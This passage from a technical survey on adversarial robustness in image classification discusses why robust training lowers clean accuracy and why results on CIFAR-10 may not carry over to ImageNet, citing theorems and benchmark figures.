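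Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the two advantages. If the ℓ∞ budget is at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Suppose p is 0.95 and a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong class and the weak ones to the right class. The classifier can be wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four out of five of these conflicts. The attacker then creates the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right. These conflicts look the same to the classifier as the natural ones, so it follows the weak features again and is right at most one time in five. One fifth of 95% is 19%, the limit in the theorem. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses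 only the strong feature can reach 95% on both clean and robust accuracy.

This trade-off depends on the dataset and the attack budget. If the strong feature were always right (p = 1), a classifier could rely on it and lose no accuracy. If the budget were 0.015 instead of 0.06, the mean of the weak features would keep the right sign about 93% of the time. In the original setup, no other feature survives the attack. More data cannot remove the trade-off there, because even someone who knew the exact distribution could not build a classifier with more than 99% on both clean and robust accuracy.

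People seem to be a counterexample to this trade-off, since small changes to a photograph rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle details that people ignore. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones, which fits this idea. But none of those networks had been trained to resist attacks, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much accuracy a robust network must lose.

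### Predictive features that are easy to change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such details in real images. They call any function f of the image a feature. With y again +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class, and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted change δ:

$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad\text{robust: }\ \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

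A non-robust feature is useful until someone attacks the image. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether ordinary networks rely on such features. The experiment attacked each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. For example, an image that a person sees as a cat might be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images was then tested on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The table gives its clean accuracy in percent. Restricted ImageNet contains images from only some of ImageNet's classes.

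| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Attacked towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Attacked towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The random version is less convincing than the fixed one because the attack may slightly alter visible features too, and a critic, Gabriel Goh, showed that a network could gain a small amount of accuracy that way. In the fixed version, every cat might be labelled "ship", so a network that learned from visible shapes would classify the test cats as ships. The 43.7% must therefore come from patterns in the attack that people do not notice and that also occur in ordinary pictures of the new class.

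Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found features of this kind in a simpler form. They used principal component analysis to describe each CIFAR-10 image by 3,072 directions, ordered from most to least variance. Removing the first 512 directions left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on the rest had about 85% clean accuracy. A network trained on only the last 1,024 directions, which contain 0.02% of the variance, still reached 39%. An attacker can easily overwrite signals this faint. A network trained on only the first 16 directions, which contain 72% of the variance, reached just 43% on test images, although it fitted at least 99% of the training images.

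This explains why ordinary training produces fragile networks, and why a robust network cannot use some of the information that makes an ordinary one accurate. It does not prove that the robust network must be less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset in which ordinary training learns to rely on a non-robust feature even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists.

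### Images of different classes are far apart

The main argument that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, with brightness levels out of 255 in brackets.

| Dataset | Attack budget | Two training images | A test and a training image |
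|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8) | 0.212 (54) | 0.220 (56) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 (1.3) | 0.180 (46) | 0.224 (57) |

The Restricted ImageNet figures exclude three pairs of duplicate images and two very noisy images. The perturbation budget there is about a third of the usual 4/255, but the classes are far enough apart for the larger budget too. Yang and colleagues did not measure the full 1,000-class ImageNet.

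They then proved that a dataset whose classes are at least 2r apart always has a perfect classifier for budgets up to r. Let 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of all images in class i. The classifier picks the class with the smallest distance:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big)$$

When images of different classes are at least 2r apart, an attack smaller than r leaves an image closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class gives the same answer. On CIFAR-10, an attacked image is at most 8 levels from its original and at least 46 from any image of another class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to these images. The synthetic dataset of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet the separation condition, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and so the two classes overlap.

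Knowing that such a classifier exists does not help much in finding it, because the proof defines it using every image that belongs to each class, including ones nobody has photographed. A classifier defined the same way from only the training images would often fail, because a new picture of a cat on grass may be closer in pixel values to a training picture of a dog on grass than to any training picture of a cat. Prach and Lampert proved that choosing the label of the nearest training image works with enough data, but for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 their guarantee would need a number of images with about 3,700 digits. Far fewer would probably be enough, because real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, but nobody knows how many are needed.

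The argument from distances is also incomplete, because it covers only the photographs in the dataset and attacked images lie between them. In the human study that accompanied the CIFAR-10 scaling laws, attacks within 8/255 turned some horses and cats into pictures that people took for dogs or birds. Such a picture is far from every dog in CIFAR-10, but if people see a dog in it, the true classes are closer together than they appear in the dataset. No classifier can match both the original label and human judgement on those images.

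Yang and colleagues also trained networks to find out why robustness costs clean accuracy in practice, and they attribute the loss to training methods that generalise poorly. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.81% clean accuracy. Adversarial training gave 99.84% on the clean training images but 83.51% on the test images, and its accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 50 points lower on test images than on training images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 48.58% to 52.32% and its clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%.

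Later theory gives some support to the view that adversarial training need not sacrifice accuracy. When there is empty space between two classes, many boundaries make equally few errors on clean images. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes a result in which adversarial training, as the budget shrinks to zero, converges to the classifier with the shortest boundary among the most accurate ones possible, so it loses no accuracy in that limit. The paper also gives guarantees for finite datasets under suitable assumptions. It is unclear how much this implies for a budget of 8/255, which is large enough to change what some images show.

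### Learning from too few images

If an accurate and robust classifier exists but training does not find it, there may be too little training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* how much more data robust learning can need than ordinary learning. Their dataset has two classes, with points scattered around the averages +θ and −θ by Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The d entries of θ have a typical size of 1. They set σ near d^(1/4), the highest noise level at which one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy.

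A learner can estimate θ by averaging n examples, with the signs of the second class reversed. Each entry of the estimate w is then off by about σ/√n. For a clean input, these errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up d terms, and the correct class wins by a score of about d. An attacker can make the errors add up instead, by pushing every entry in the harmful direction. That lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w, which is roughly εdσ/√n when the errors are large. The attack fails only if this is smaller than d:

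$$\frac{\varepsilon d\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}\lesssim d\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\gtrsim\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning method has a robust accuracy close to 50%, the same as guessing. For 3,072 pixel values, √d is about 55, so at a fixed ε, robust learning needs tens of times more data, up to unknown constants. The result depends on the data, however. On a second invented dataset whose features are all +1 or −1, rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes the attack, and one example is enough again. Adding such a step helped on MNIST, a dataset of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

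The results for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network are consistent with too little training data. The network had about 87% clean and 47% robust accuracy on test images, while its robust accuracy on training images was about 50 points higher, close to perfect. It was large enough to resist attacks on nearly every training image, but that robustness did not carry over to new images.

Prach and Lampert built a more extreme case. In their dataset, a randomly chosen rule assigns a label to each pattern of large features, each of which is +1 or −1. The sign of one additional, tiny feature also reveals the label. A classifier that reads the tiny feature has 100% clean accuracy, and one that knows the rule has 100% robust accuracy. But an attacker can set the tiny feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of each pattern separately. For 50,000 training examples, their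 construction uses 22 large features, which makes about 4.2 million patterns. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them and the learner can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

Both theorems explain low robust accuracy, but neither explains why clean accuracy should fall. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, supply that part, and their simplest example has only three numbers per input. Suppose the true answer is 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ + 1·x₃ and the single training input is (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner takes the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Now add a second input, (1, 1, 0), with its correct answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are (½, ½, 1). The weight on x₁ has improved, but the weight on x₂ has gone from right to wrong. If x₂ has a variance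 of 10 and x₁ a variance of 1, the average squared error on new inputs is

$$1\cdot(0-1)^2+10\cdot 0^2=1\ \text{ before},\qquad 1\cdot(\tfrac12-1)^2+10\cdot(\tfrac12)^2=2.75\ \text{ after}$$

The second input represents an attacked image with the right label. Although the information it gave was correct, it increased the learner's error because there was not enough data to determine the remaining weights. With enough inputs to determine all three weights, the error would be zero.

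Their remedy is robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues had used to add 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear problems like the example, this method reaches the best possible robust error without raising the clean error. On CIFAR-10 it had better clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training for every number of labelled images they tried, and it helped most when there were few. It also removed most of the trade-off in a small constructed problem in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group. The extra images seem essential, because when Yang and colleagues ran the method on labelled CIFAR-10 images alone, clean accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.1%, hardly better than adversarial training's 83.5%.

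### What more data and larger networks changed

If robustness lowers clean accuracy because there is too little training data, adding data should shrink the loss, but if the images themselves force the trade-off, the loss should remain however much data there is.

Early experiments disagreed about how the amount of training data affects the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but that robust networks fell behind ordinary ones as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10, where the gap narrowed as they added labelled images. Neither group could use much more data than the standard training sets, and the effect in Tsipras and colleagues' plots is weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

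Later results favour the data explanation. The clean accuracy of adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16s rose from 85.29% without extra images to 93.25% with good synthetic images. Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-70-16, so used a smaller related network with 95.34% accuracy as the baseline. Relative to that network, the loss in clean accuracy shrank from 10.1 points to 2.1, although the ordinary network would also improve with more data.

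The yearly averages on RobustBench moved in the same direction. On CIFAR-10 the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 93.16% for 2023, then fell to 91.42% for 2024. On ImageNet it rose from 60.25% in 2020 to 77.35% in 2024. Over the same years the best ordinary classifier stayed at 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 90.20% to 91.00% on ImageNet. Robust models therefore closed part of the gap with ordinary classifiers, though the mix of architectures also changed.

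The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues also fits the current records badly. The most robust CIFAR-10 vision transformer has 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy, which the theorem allows only if p is at least 94.6%. A classifier that used only a feature of that strength would have 94.6% on both measures, so giving up 1.1 more points of clean accuracy should add almost 20 points of robust accuracy. But raising the TRADES weight β lowered the clean accuracy of one of Wu and colleagues' transformers without making it noticeably more robust. The comparison is crude, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes and features of every strength. Still, most of the remaining gap between clean and robust accuracy seems to have some other cause.

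Limited data only partly explains low robustness. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learning method, including one that trains a diffusion model on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, generates millions more and trains a classifier on them. Such methods raised robust accuracy from 47% to about 75% without any new photographs, so CIFAR-10 contained enough information for much more robustness than networks were getting from it in 2018. The training methods were part of the problem, as Yang and colleagues had argued.

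Network size alone explains less. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* cites Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that robust classifiers need more complicated boundaries than ordinary ones, so a network that is too simple loses accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues' network fully fitted its training set, which counts against this explanation at 50,000 images. So does an experiment by Prach and Lampert, in which one architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending only on the loss function. (The certified figure is a proven lower bound for a small ℓ2 budget of 36/255.) In their tests on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy, while more computation on the same data had much less effect. Network size matters once data are plentiful, as the adversarial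 training runs on web images showed.

Some evidence fits several explanations equally well. For exact architecture matches, the average loss of clean accuracy is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. The larger loss could arise because CIFAR-100 divides the same number of training images among 100 classes, leaving a tenth as many per class, or because its finer distinctions depend more on faint detail. On CIFAR-10, the loss is 4.0 points at the milder ℓ2 budget of 0.5, as expected under any of the explanations.

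Limited data and imperfect training probably account for most of the clean accuracy lost so far. A smaller part, of uncertain size, probably comes from images whose content the attack really changes, and that part will remain at a perturbation size of 8/255. The problem is far from solved in practice. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and lists both the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues and non-robust features among the explanations for it.

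### Defences that do not train on attacks

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues holds for any classifier, so it would also limit a purifier followed by an ordinary network if real images had the structure it assumes. The example of Raghunathan and colleagues does not apply to purification, because the network behind a purifier never has to fit attacked images.

A purifier loses clean accuracy because its noise hides detail. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's noise is about 40 brightness levels. Pixel values vary by about 63 levels, so the 2,560 directions that hold 2% of the variance have an average spread of around 10 levels each. The noise is about four times as large as the signal in these directions, from which Prach and Lampert got 85% accuracy. The diffusion model can only infer the missing detail from the coarse structure that survives, so purification, like adversarial training, gives up faint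 features that help on clean images.

By the separation theorem, a purifier that moved every attacked image to the nearest natural image would make the system accurate and robust on well-separated classes, provided the classifier labelled natural images perfectly. Real purifiers instead leave images further from the originals than the attack did.

Plain CLIP was trained on several hundred million images, yet its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is zero even at 2/255, so data alone does not produce robustness. Tsipras and colleagues similarly proved that, on their dataset, a linear classifier that minimises the ordinary loss over the whole distribution, as if it had unlimited data, has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the loss under attack instead gives clean and robust accuracy of p.

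Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images weakens its zero-shot ability somewhat, but this loss comes from changing a pretrained network rather than from robustness itself. The fine-tuned networks also discard detail. Nie and colleagues compared the layer that turns image patches into vectors in plain CLIP and in FARE, and found that FARE's version amplifies gradual changes in brightness and suppresses rapid ones. The output of FARE's next layer, the first to use attention, is almost the same whatever the image. Its output for a plain white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in plain CLIP. Replacing plain CLIP's early layers with FARE's lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet.

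Defences that don't change CLIP's weights lose clean accuracy only when they alter clean images, as test-time counterattack does when it modifies every image. If a defence uses a detector, the loss depends on the detection threshold, because a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also causes the defence to alter more clean images. Reported results don't show this loss when the attack ignores the detector.

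## Why results on CIFAR-10 may not hold on ImageNet

Many defences have reliable results only on CIFAR-10, where training and testing take far less compute. ImageNet differs in image size, perturbation budget, number of classes and amount of training data, so a defence may do worse there for any of several reasons. A few experiments hold some of these differences fixed, which helps separate their effects.

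### The geometry of the two budgets

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε makes the longest possible change by moving all d values of the image by ε. Its ℓ2 length is then ε√d, which for the usual budgets gives

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 1.74\ \text{ on CIFAR-10},\qquad \tfrac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 6.09\ \text{ on ImageNet}$$

An attacker on ImageNet can change each pixel value by only half as much as on CIFAR-10 but controls 49 times as many values, so the whole perturbation can be 3.5 times as large in L2 norm.

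This makes the ImageNet attack look stronger than it is, because distances between images also grow with the number of values. Copying each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image into a 7×7 block gives a 224×224 image with the same content. This makes the distance between any two images seven times as large, and raises the length of a change of 8/255 to every value from 1.74 to 12.2. At the same resolution, the ImageNet budget of 6.09 is therefore half the CIFAR-10 budget.

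### Does a larger input make a network easier to attack?

A simple argument suggests that it does. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the worst attack lowers it by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

If a linear classifier's weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√d for d input values so that the score keeps the same spread at any image size, the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to √d. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 would then let the same L∞ budget shift the score seven times as far.

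But trained weights need not be random. If a network gives each of the 49 copies of a pixel 1/49 of the original weight, the sum stays the same and the attacker gains nothing. The effect of higher resolution therefore depends on whether the network responds to patterns finer than the objects it has to recognise. Adversarial training discourages such responses, which may be why Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L became slightly more robust when they tested it at 320×320, even though the attacker could change twice as many values.

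*Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) provides the most useful evidence. It used the same low-compute form of adversarial training to train ResNet-50s on ImageNet and on CIFAR images enlarged to 224×224. All the models had the same number of input values and the same perturbation budget of 5/255, and were tested with 20 steps of PGD.

| Dataset | Classes | Real training images per class | Robust accuracy (%) |
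|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, enlarged | 10 | 5,000 | 53.11 |
| CIFAR-100, enlarged | 100 | 500 | 29.54 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,300 | about 27 |

Input size cannot explain the 26-point gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because it was the same for both. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, and they are similarly small, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is close to that on ImageNet. The number of classes and the number of images per class seem to matter much more than the number of pixels. However, these are old networks with modest accuracy, and several differences between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may cancel out.

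### Enlarged CIFAR-10 images

The CLIP networks in most robustness studies take images of 224×224 pixels, so a CIFAR-10 image must be enlarged before CLIP can classify it. An attacker who perturbs the original image controls 3,072 values, as on RobustBench, while one who perturbs the enlarged image controls 150,528 and can add patterns finer than one original pixel.

Let A₃₂(ε) be the worst-case accuracy when the attack comes before the enlargement and A₂₂₄(ε) when it comes after. Then

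$$A_{224}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;A_{32}(\varepsilon)$$

because the later attacker can copy anything the earlier one does. Enlarging a changed image by copying pixels also enlarges the change, and no value moves by more than before. (Smoother methods of enlargement can overshoot slightly.)

A network can be much less robust to changes in an enlarged image than to changes in the original. Suppose each pixel becomes 49 copies, and the network gives 25 copies of one pixel a weight of +1 and the other 24 a weight of −1. Enlarging makes the copies equal, so changing the original pixel by ε moves the score by only ε. An attacker who can change each copy separately by up to ε can move it by 49ε. Testing on unaltered enlarged images would not reveal this weakness, because the copies in them are always equal.

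CLIP studies usually also use a smaller budget on CIFAR-10, 4/255 or less instead of 8/255. An attacker at 32×32 with the larger budget can shift a whole pixel by 8 levels, which an attacker at 224×224 with the smaller budget cannot do, but the attacker at 224×224 can add patterns too fine for a 32×32 image. Neither robust accuracy is therefore a bound on the other, and a CLIP model and a RobustBench network that both score 37% on CIFAR-10 are resisting different threats.

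*Quality Text, Robust Vision* describes resizing the images in every test set, including CIFAR-10, to 224×224 and then running AutoAttack at 4/255. This implies that the attack follows the enlargement, although the paper does not state the order explicitly. Schlarmann and colleagues probably used the same order, because a new test of their public ViT-L/14 weights in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* gave similar results. It found robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 36.7% for TeCoA and 38.0% for FARE, while Schlarmann and colleagues had measured 37.1% and 34.6%. Both groups used 1,000 images, so the differences are within sampling error, and a different order would probably have produced a larger gap.

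An evaluator could get a figure comparable with RobustBench by treating the enlargement as the first layer of the classifier, attacking the 32×32 image at 8/255 and backpropagating through the resizing, which is easy to differentiate. Debenedetti and colleagues instead adapted the network, reducing the stride of the first convolutions in their XCiT models from two pixels to one so that the models could take in CIFAR-10 images at their original size.

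### Images per class

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks owe much of their accuracy to generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million different ones, or 30 million per class. The same number per class for ImageNet would be 30 billion images. Each would have 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the set would be 4,900 times as large, or about 4.5 petabytes uncompressed compared with less than one terabyte for CIFAR-10.

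DiffPure's ImageNet model takes about 0.04 seconds per pass on an H100. At that speed, generating the images in 20 passes each would take about 760 years on one chip, or nine months on 1,000. A generator that needs four passes would cut this to about two months. Training would take more computation than generating the images. Bartoldson and colleagues used about 1.4×10²¹ operations to train their best model, and scaling that by 4,900 gives 7×10²⁴. Networks designed for ImageNet would need far fewer because they shrink the image in their first layers, but they would still need many more than any adversarial training run described in the papers on either dataset.

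ImageNet may not need as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. Many of its classes share features such as fur, wheels and leaves, so a picture of one class can help a network learn others. The billion-parameter ViT of Wang, Li and colleagues, trained mostly on web images without class labels, has a robust accuracy only about four points below the CIFAR-10 record, though at half the perturbation budget. The leading ImageNet results use real rather than generated images, so they give little indication of how well the CIFAR-10 approach of training on generated images would work. Bartoldson and colleagues say their scaling laws still need testing with Vision Transformers on ImageNet.

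### More classes and finer distinctions

A classifier with more classes has more ways to be wrong, and some of the classes are bound to be similar. Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained their smallest XCiT on ImageNet at 8/255, then fine-tuned it separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size. It had 90.06% clean and 56.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but 67.34% and 32.19% on CIFAR-100. Under attack, it still classified 62% of the images it had originally got right on CIFAR-10, compared with 48% on CIFAR-100. Some of the extra loss must come from CIFAR-100 having a tenth as many images per class, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of having more classes.

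In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found signs that robustness conflicts with telling similar classes apart. They trained networks on ImageNet with different ℓ2 budgets and measured the clean accuracy of the networks' features on 12 other datasets. The best budget was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the others, which include aircraft, cars and bird species.

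One explanation uses an imaginary dataset whose two classes differ only in the brightness of one pixel, by an amount δ. An ordinary network can learn to tell the classes apart however small δ is. A network trained to ignore all changes up to size ε cannot do so if ε is larger than δ.

Enlarging CIFAR-10 images makes the dataset an easy case because it multiplies the distance between classes by seven. An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 on an enlarged image equals only 0.43 on the original, close to the 0.5 that researchers use on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the images of all 12 datasets to 32×32 and enlarging them again. The datasets then responded to the training budget in much the same way, which suggests that resolution accounted for most of the earlier differences.

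ImageNet's labels are also ambiguous. Each photograph has one label even when it shows several objects, so an attack counts as a success if it makes the classifier name another object in the picture. Attacks can also change what people see, as some did on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet pictures also fooled people, more easily when the changes were made by attacking a robust network. Nobody seems to have estimated how many of RobustBench's ImageNet images changes of up to 4/255 can alter for people in this way, so the ceiling on robust accuracy could be higher or lower on ImageNet than the roughly 90% suggested for CIFAR-10.

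### Web data that may contain the test images

ImageNet's photographs came from the web, as did the training images of CLIP and of the ViT trained by Wang, Li and colleagues, so those training sets may contain copies or near copies of some test images. Such copies would inflate robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, because adversarially trained networks are far more robust on images they have trained on.

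Suppose 5% of the test images had copies in the training data and the network classified all of those correctly under attack. A measured robust accuracy of 71.0% would then correspond to 69.5% on the other images, and a clean accuracy of 83.9% would correspond to 83.1%. This case is pessimistic, because Wang, Li and colleagues' first training stage used each web image only about four times, too few for a network to memorise most of them. Copies could not explain the ViT's 11-point lead in robust accuracy over the Swin-L, but they could explain a difference of a point or two between web-trained models. Retesting without the validation images that have near copies in the web collection would show how large the effect is.

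The risk is smaller for the synthetic images used on CIFAR-10, at least when the generator has learned only from the 50,000 training images.

### Weaker tests on ImageNet

AutoAttack took 5.4 hours per 1,000 images on one large model that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested. At that speed, it would take 27 hours on RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images and over 11 days on all 50,000. Researchers therefore use fewer images, fewer attack steps or both, as Lee and Kim did with their 20-step attacks on purifiers.

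Debenedetti and colleagues tested how many steps PGD needs on ImageNet by attacking single images with between 1 and 500 steps, each from 20 random starts. For both a robust XCiT and a robust ResNet-50, the loss reached its maximum only with 100 steps or more. The 20 steps commonly used on ImageNet are therefore too few for PGD to reach its full strength. The number of steps can change the ranking of models as well as their scores, as it did for the two largest XCiT models.

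Researchers also test training choices less on ImageNet. Debenedetti and colleagues developed their recipe by training 32 small networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes, because they estimated that the same search on the full dataset would take over 2,600 hours on Google's TPU chips.

Even within ImageNet, results on 100 classes can be an unreliable guide to results on all 1,000. Raising the perturbation budget gradually over ten epochs added 3.4 points of robust accuracy on 100 classes but only 0.7 on all 1,000. Removing heavy augmentation added 3.8 points on 100 classes and 9.4 on 1,000. Random Erasing did not change robust accuracy on the subset but lowered it by 1.2 points on the full dataset. The full test also used a larger network and a stronger attack, so the number of classes may not be the only reason for these differences. The two most important choices helped in both tests, but by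 different amounts.

Testing with fewer attack steps on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 overstates robust accuracy on ImageNet. A defence that already looks much worse on ImageNet is therefore probably worse still, and one that seems to do equally well on both datasets may do so only because the ImageNet test is weaker.

### The same method on both datasets

The effect of adversarially training a larger or better-prepared network seems to have the same direction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not the same size. The next table combines two results from Debenedetti and colleagues. The ImageNet column gives AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255. For the CIFAR-10 column, they trained the same designs on ImageNet at 8/255, fine-tuned them for 20 epochs with the TRADES loss and tested them at 8/255. All figures are percentages.

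| Network and ImageNet training | ImageNet robust | CIFAR-10 robust |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12, heavy augmentation | 28.70 | 54.37 |
| XCiT-S12, light recipe | 41.78 | 56.14 |
| XCiT-M12, light recipe | 45.24 | 57.27 |
| XCiT-L12, light recipe | 47.60 | 57.58 |

The order is the same in both columns, but a 13-point gain on ImageNet corresponds to a gain of less than two points on CIFAR-10, where the difference between the two largest networks is too small to mean anything. Someone who compared these recipes only on CIFAR-10 would conclude that augmentation hardly matters.

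In Lee and Kim's tests, purification was behind adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and slightly ahead on ImageNet. That reversal is probably due more to the old ResNet-50s in the ImageNet comparison than to the datasets, since modern adversarially trained networks are ahead on both. Likelihood maximisation fared far worse, with LM-EDM keeping only about a quarter of its CIFAR-10 robust accuracy on ImageNet.

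The ranking of fine-tuned CLIP models depends on their training dataset. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* compares five methods, each used to fine-tune a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy (%) at 4/255 on 1,000 images from each dataset.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.8 | 32.2 |
| TGA-ZSR | 31.1 | 24.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| FARE | 20.0 | 30.7 |
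| QT-AFT | 19.6 | 33.2 |

TeCoA leads QT-AFT by 13 points on ImageNet, but the two are level within sampling error on CIFAR-10. With the larger ViT-L/14, TeCoA was again first on ImageNet, at 42.0% against 33.2% for FARE and 32.3% for QT-AFT, but last on CIFAR-10, at 36.7% against 38.0% for FARE and 40.6% for QT-AFT. The advantage TeCoA gets from ImageNet's labels did not carry over to CIFAR-10 in either comparison. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because Cui and colleagues retrained these methods on a smaller network at 2/255 and found TeCoA no more robust than FARE on ImageNet.

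The ranking of architectures can also change with the amount of data. Plain ViTs beat convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 when trained with generated images, but on ImageNet only when trained with web images. A ranking may therefore be more likely to transfer between datasets when both have plenty of data.

### Settings chosen for CIFAR

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, tested one training method with the same settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes at 224×224. They had the network pick a class, sometimes at random, and rewarded correct picks instead of computing a loss from the correct label. They combined this with adversarial training on single-step attacks of 3/255, using a TRADES loss whose β rose from 1 to 6.

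The table compares this combination with ordinary adversarial training under the same settings, using a small six-layer convolutional network. Robust accuracy is the percentage of images the network classified correctly against all four AutoAttack components.

| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, robust | With rewards, clean | With rewards, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.03 | 19.55 | 86.29 | 32.41 |
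| CIFAR-100 | 63.30 | 13.95 | 56.54 | 15.14 |
| ImageNet-100 | 58.00 | 8.08 | 45.92 | 8.94 |

On CIFAR-10 the method gained 12.9 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100 it gained only 0.9 points of robust accuracy and lost 12.1 points of clean accuracy. Zou and colleagues suggest that their adversarial training settings, designed mainly for CIFAR, need tuning for larger and more complex images. Adding those settings to the reward method on ImageNet-100 raised its accuracy under PGD only from 18.04% to 18.24%, while clean accuracy fell from 55.60% to 45.92%. Most of the same decline appears on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32×32, so image size cannot be the whole explanation. A six-layer network may be too small for 100 classes.

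The robust accuracy figures are individually unreliable. Under the same AutoAttack test on CIFAR-10, an undefended network with ordinary training kept 11.6% accuracy, whereas such networks normally drop to zero at the usual budget. The study's main PGD test used an ℓ2 budget of 7.0 on all three datasets. Spread evenly over an image, that budget allows a change of 32 brightness levels per colour value on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 5 on ImageNet-100, so the two attacks are very different. An undefended ResNet-18 kept about 45% accuracy on both datasets, which means the attack was failing. The loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 is a firmer result because it does not depend on any attack.

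### What carries over

Features learned by adversarial training on ImageNet are useful on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained only a new final layer on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy was 95.50% with features from the best robust network and 81.29% with features from the best ordinary one. When they trained all the weights, the figures were 98.70% and 97.72%. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy does not explain why their features transferred better.

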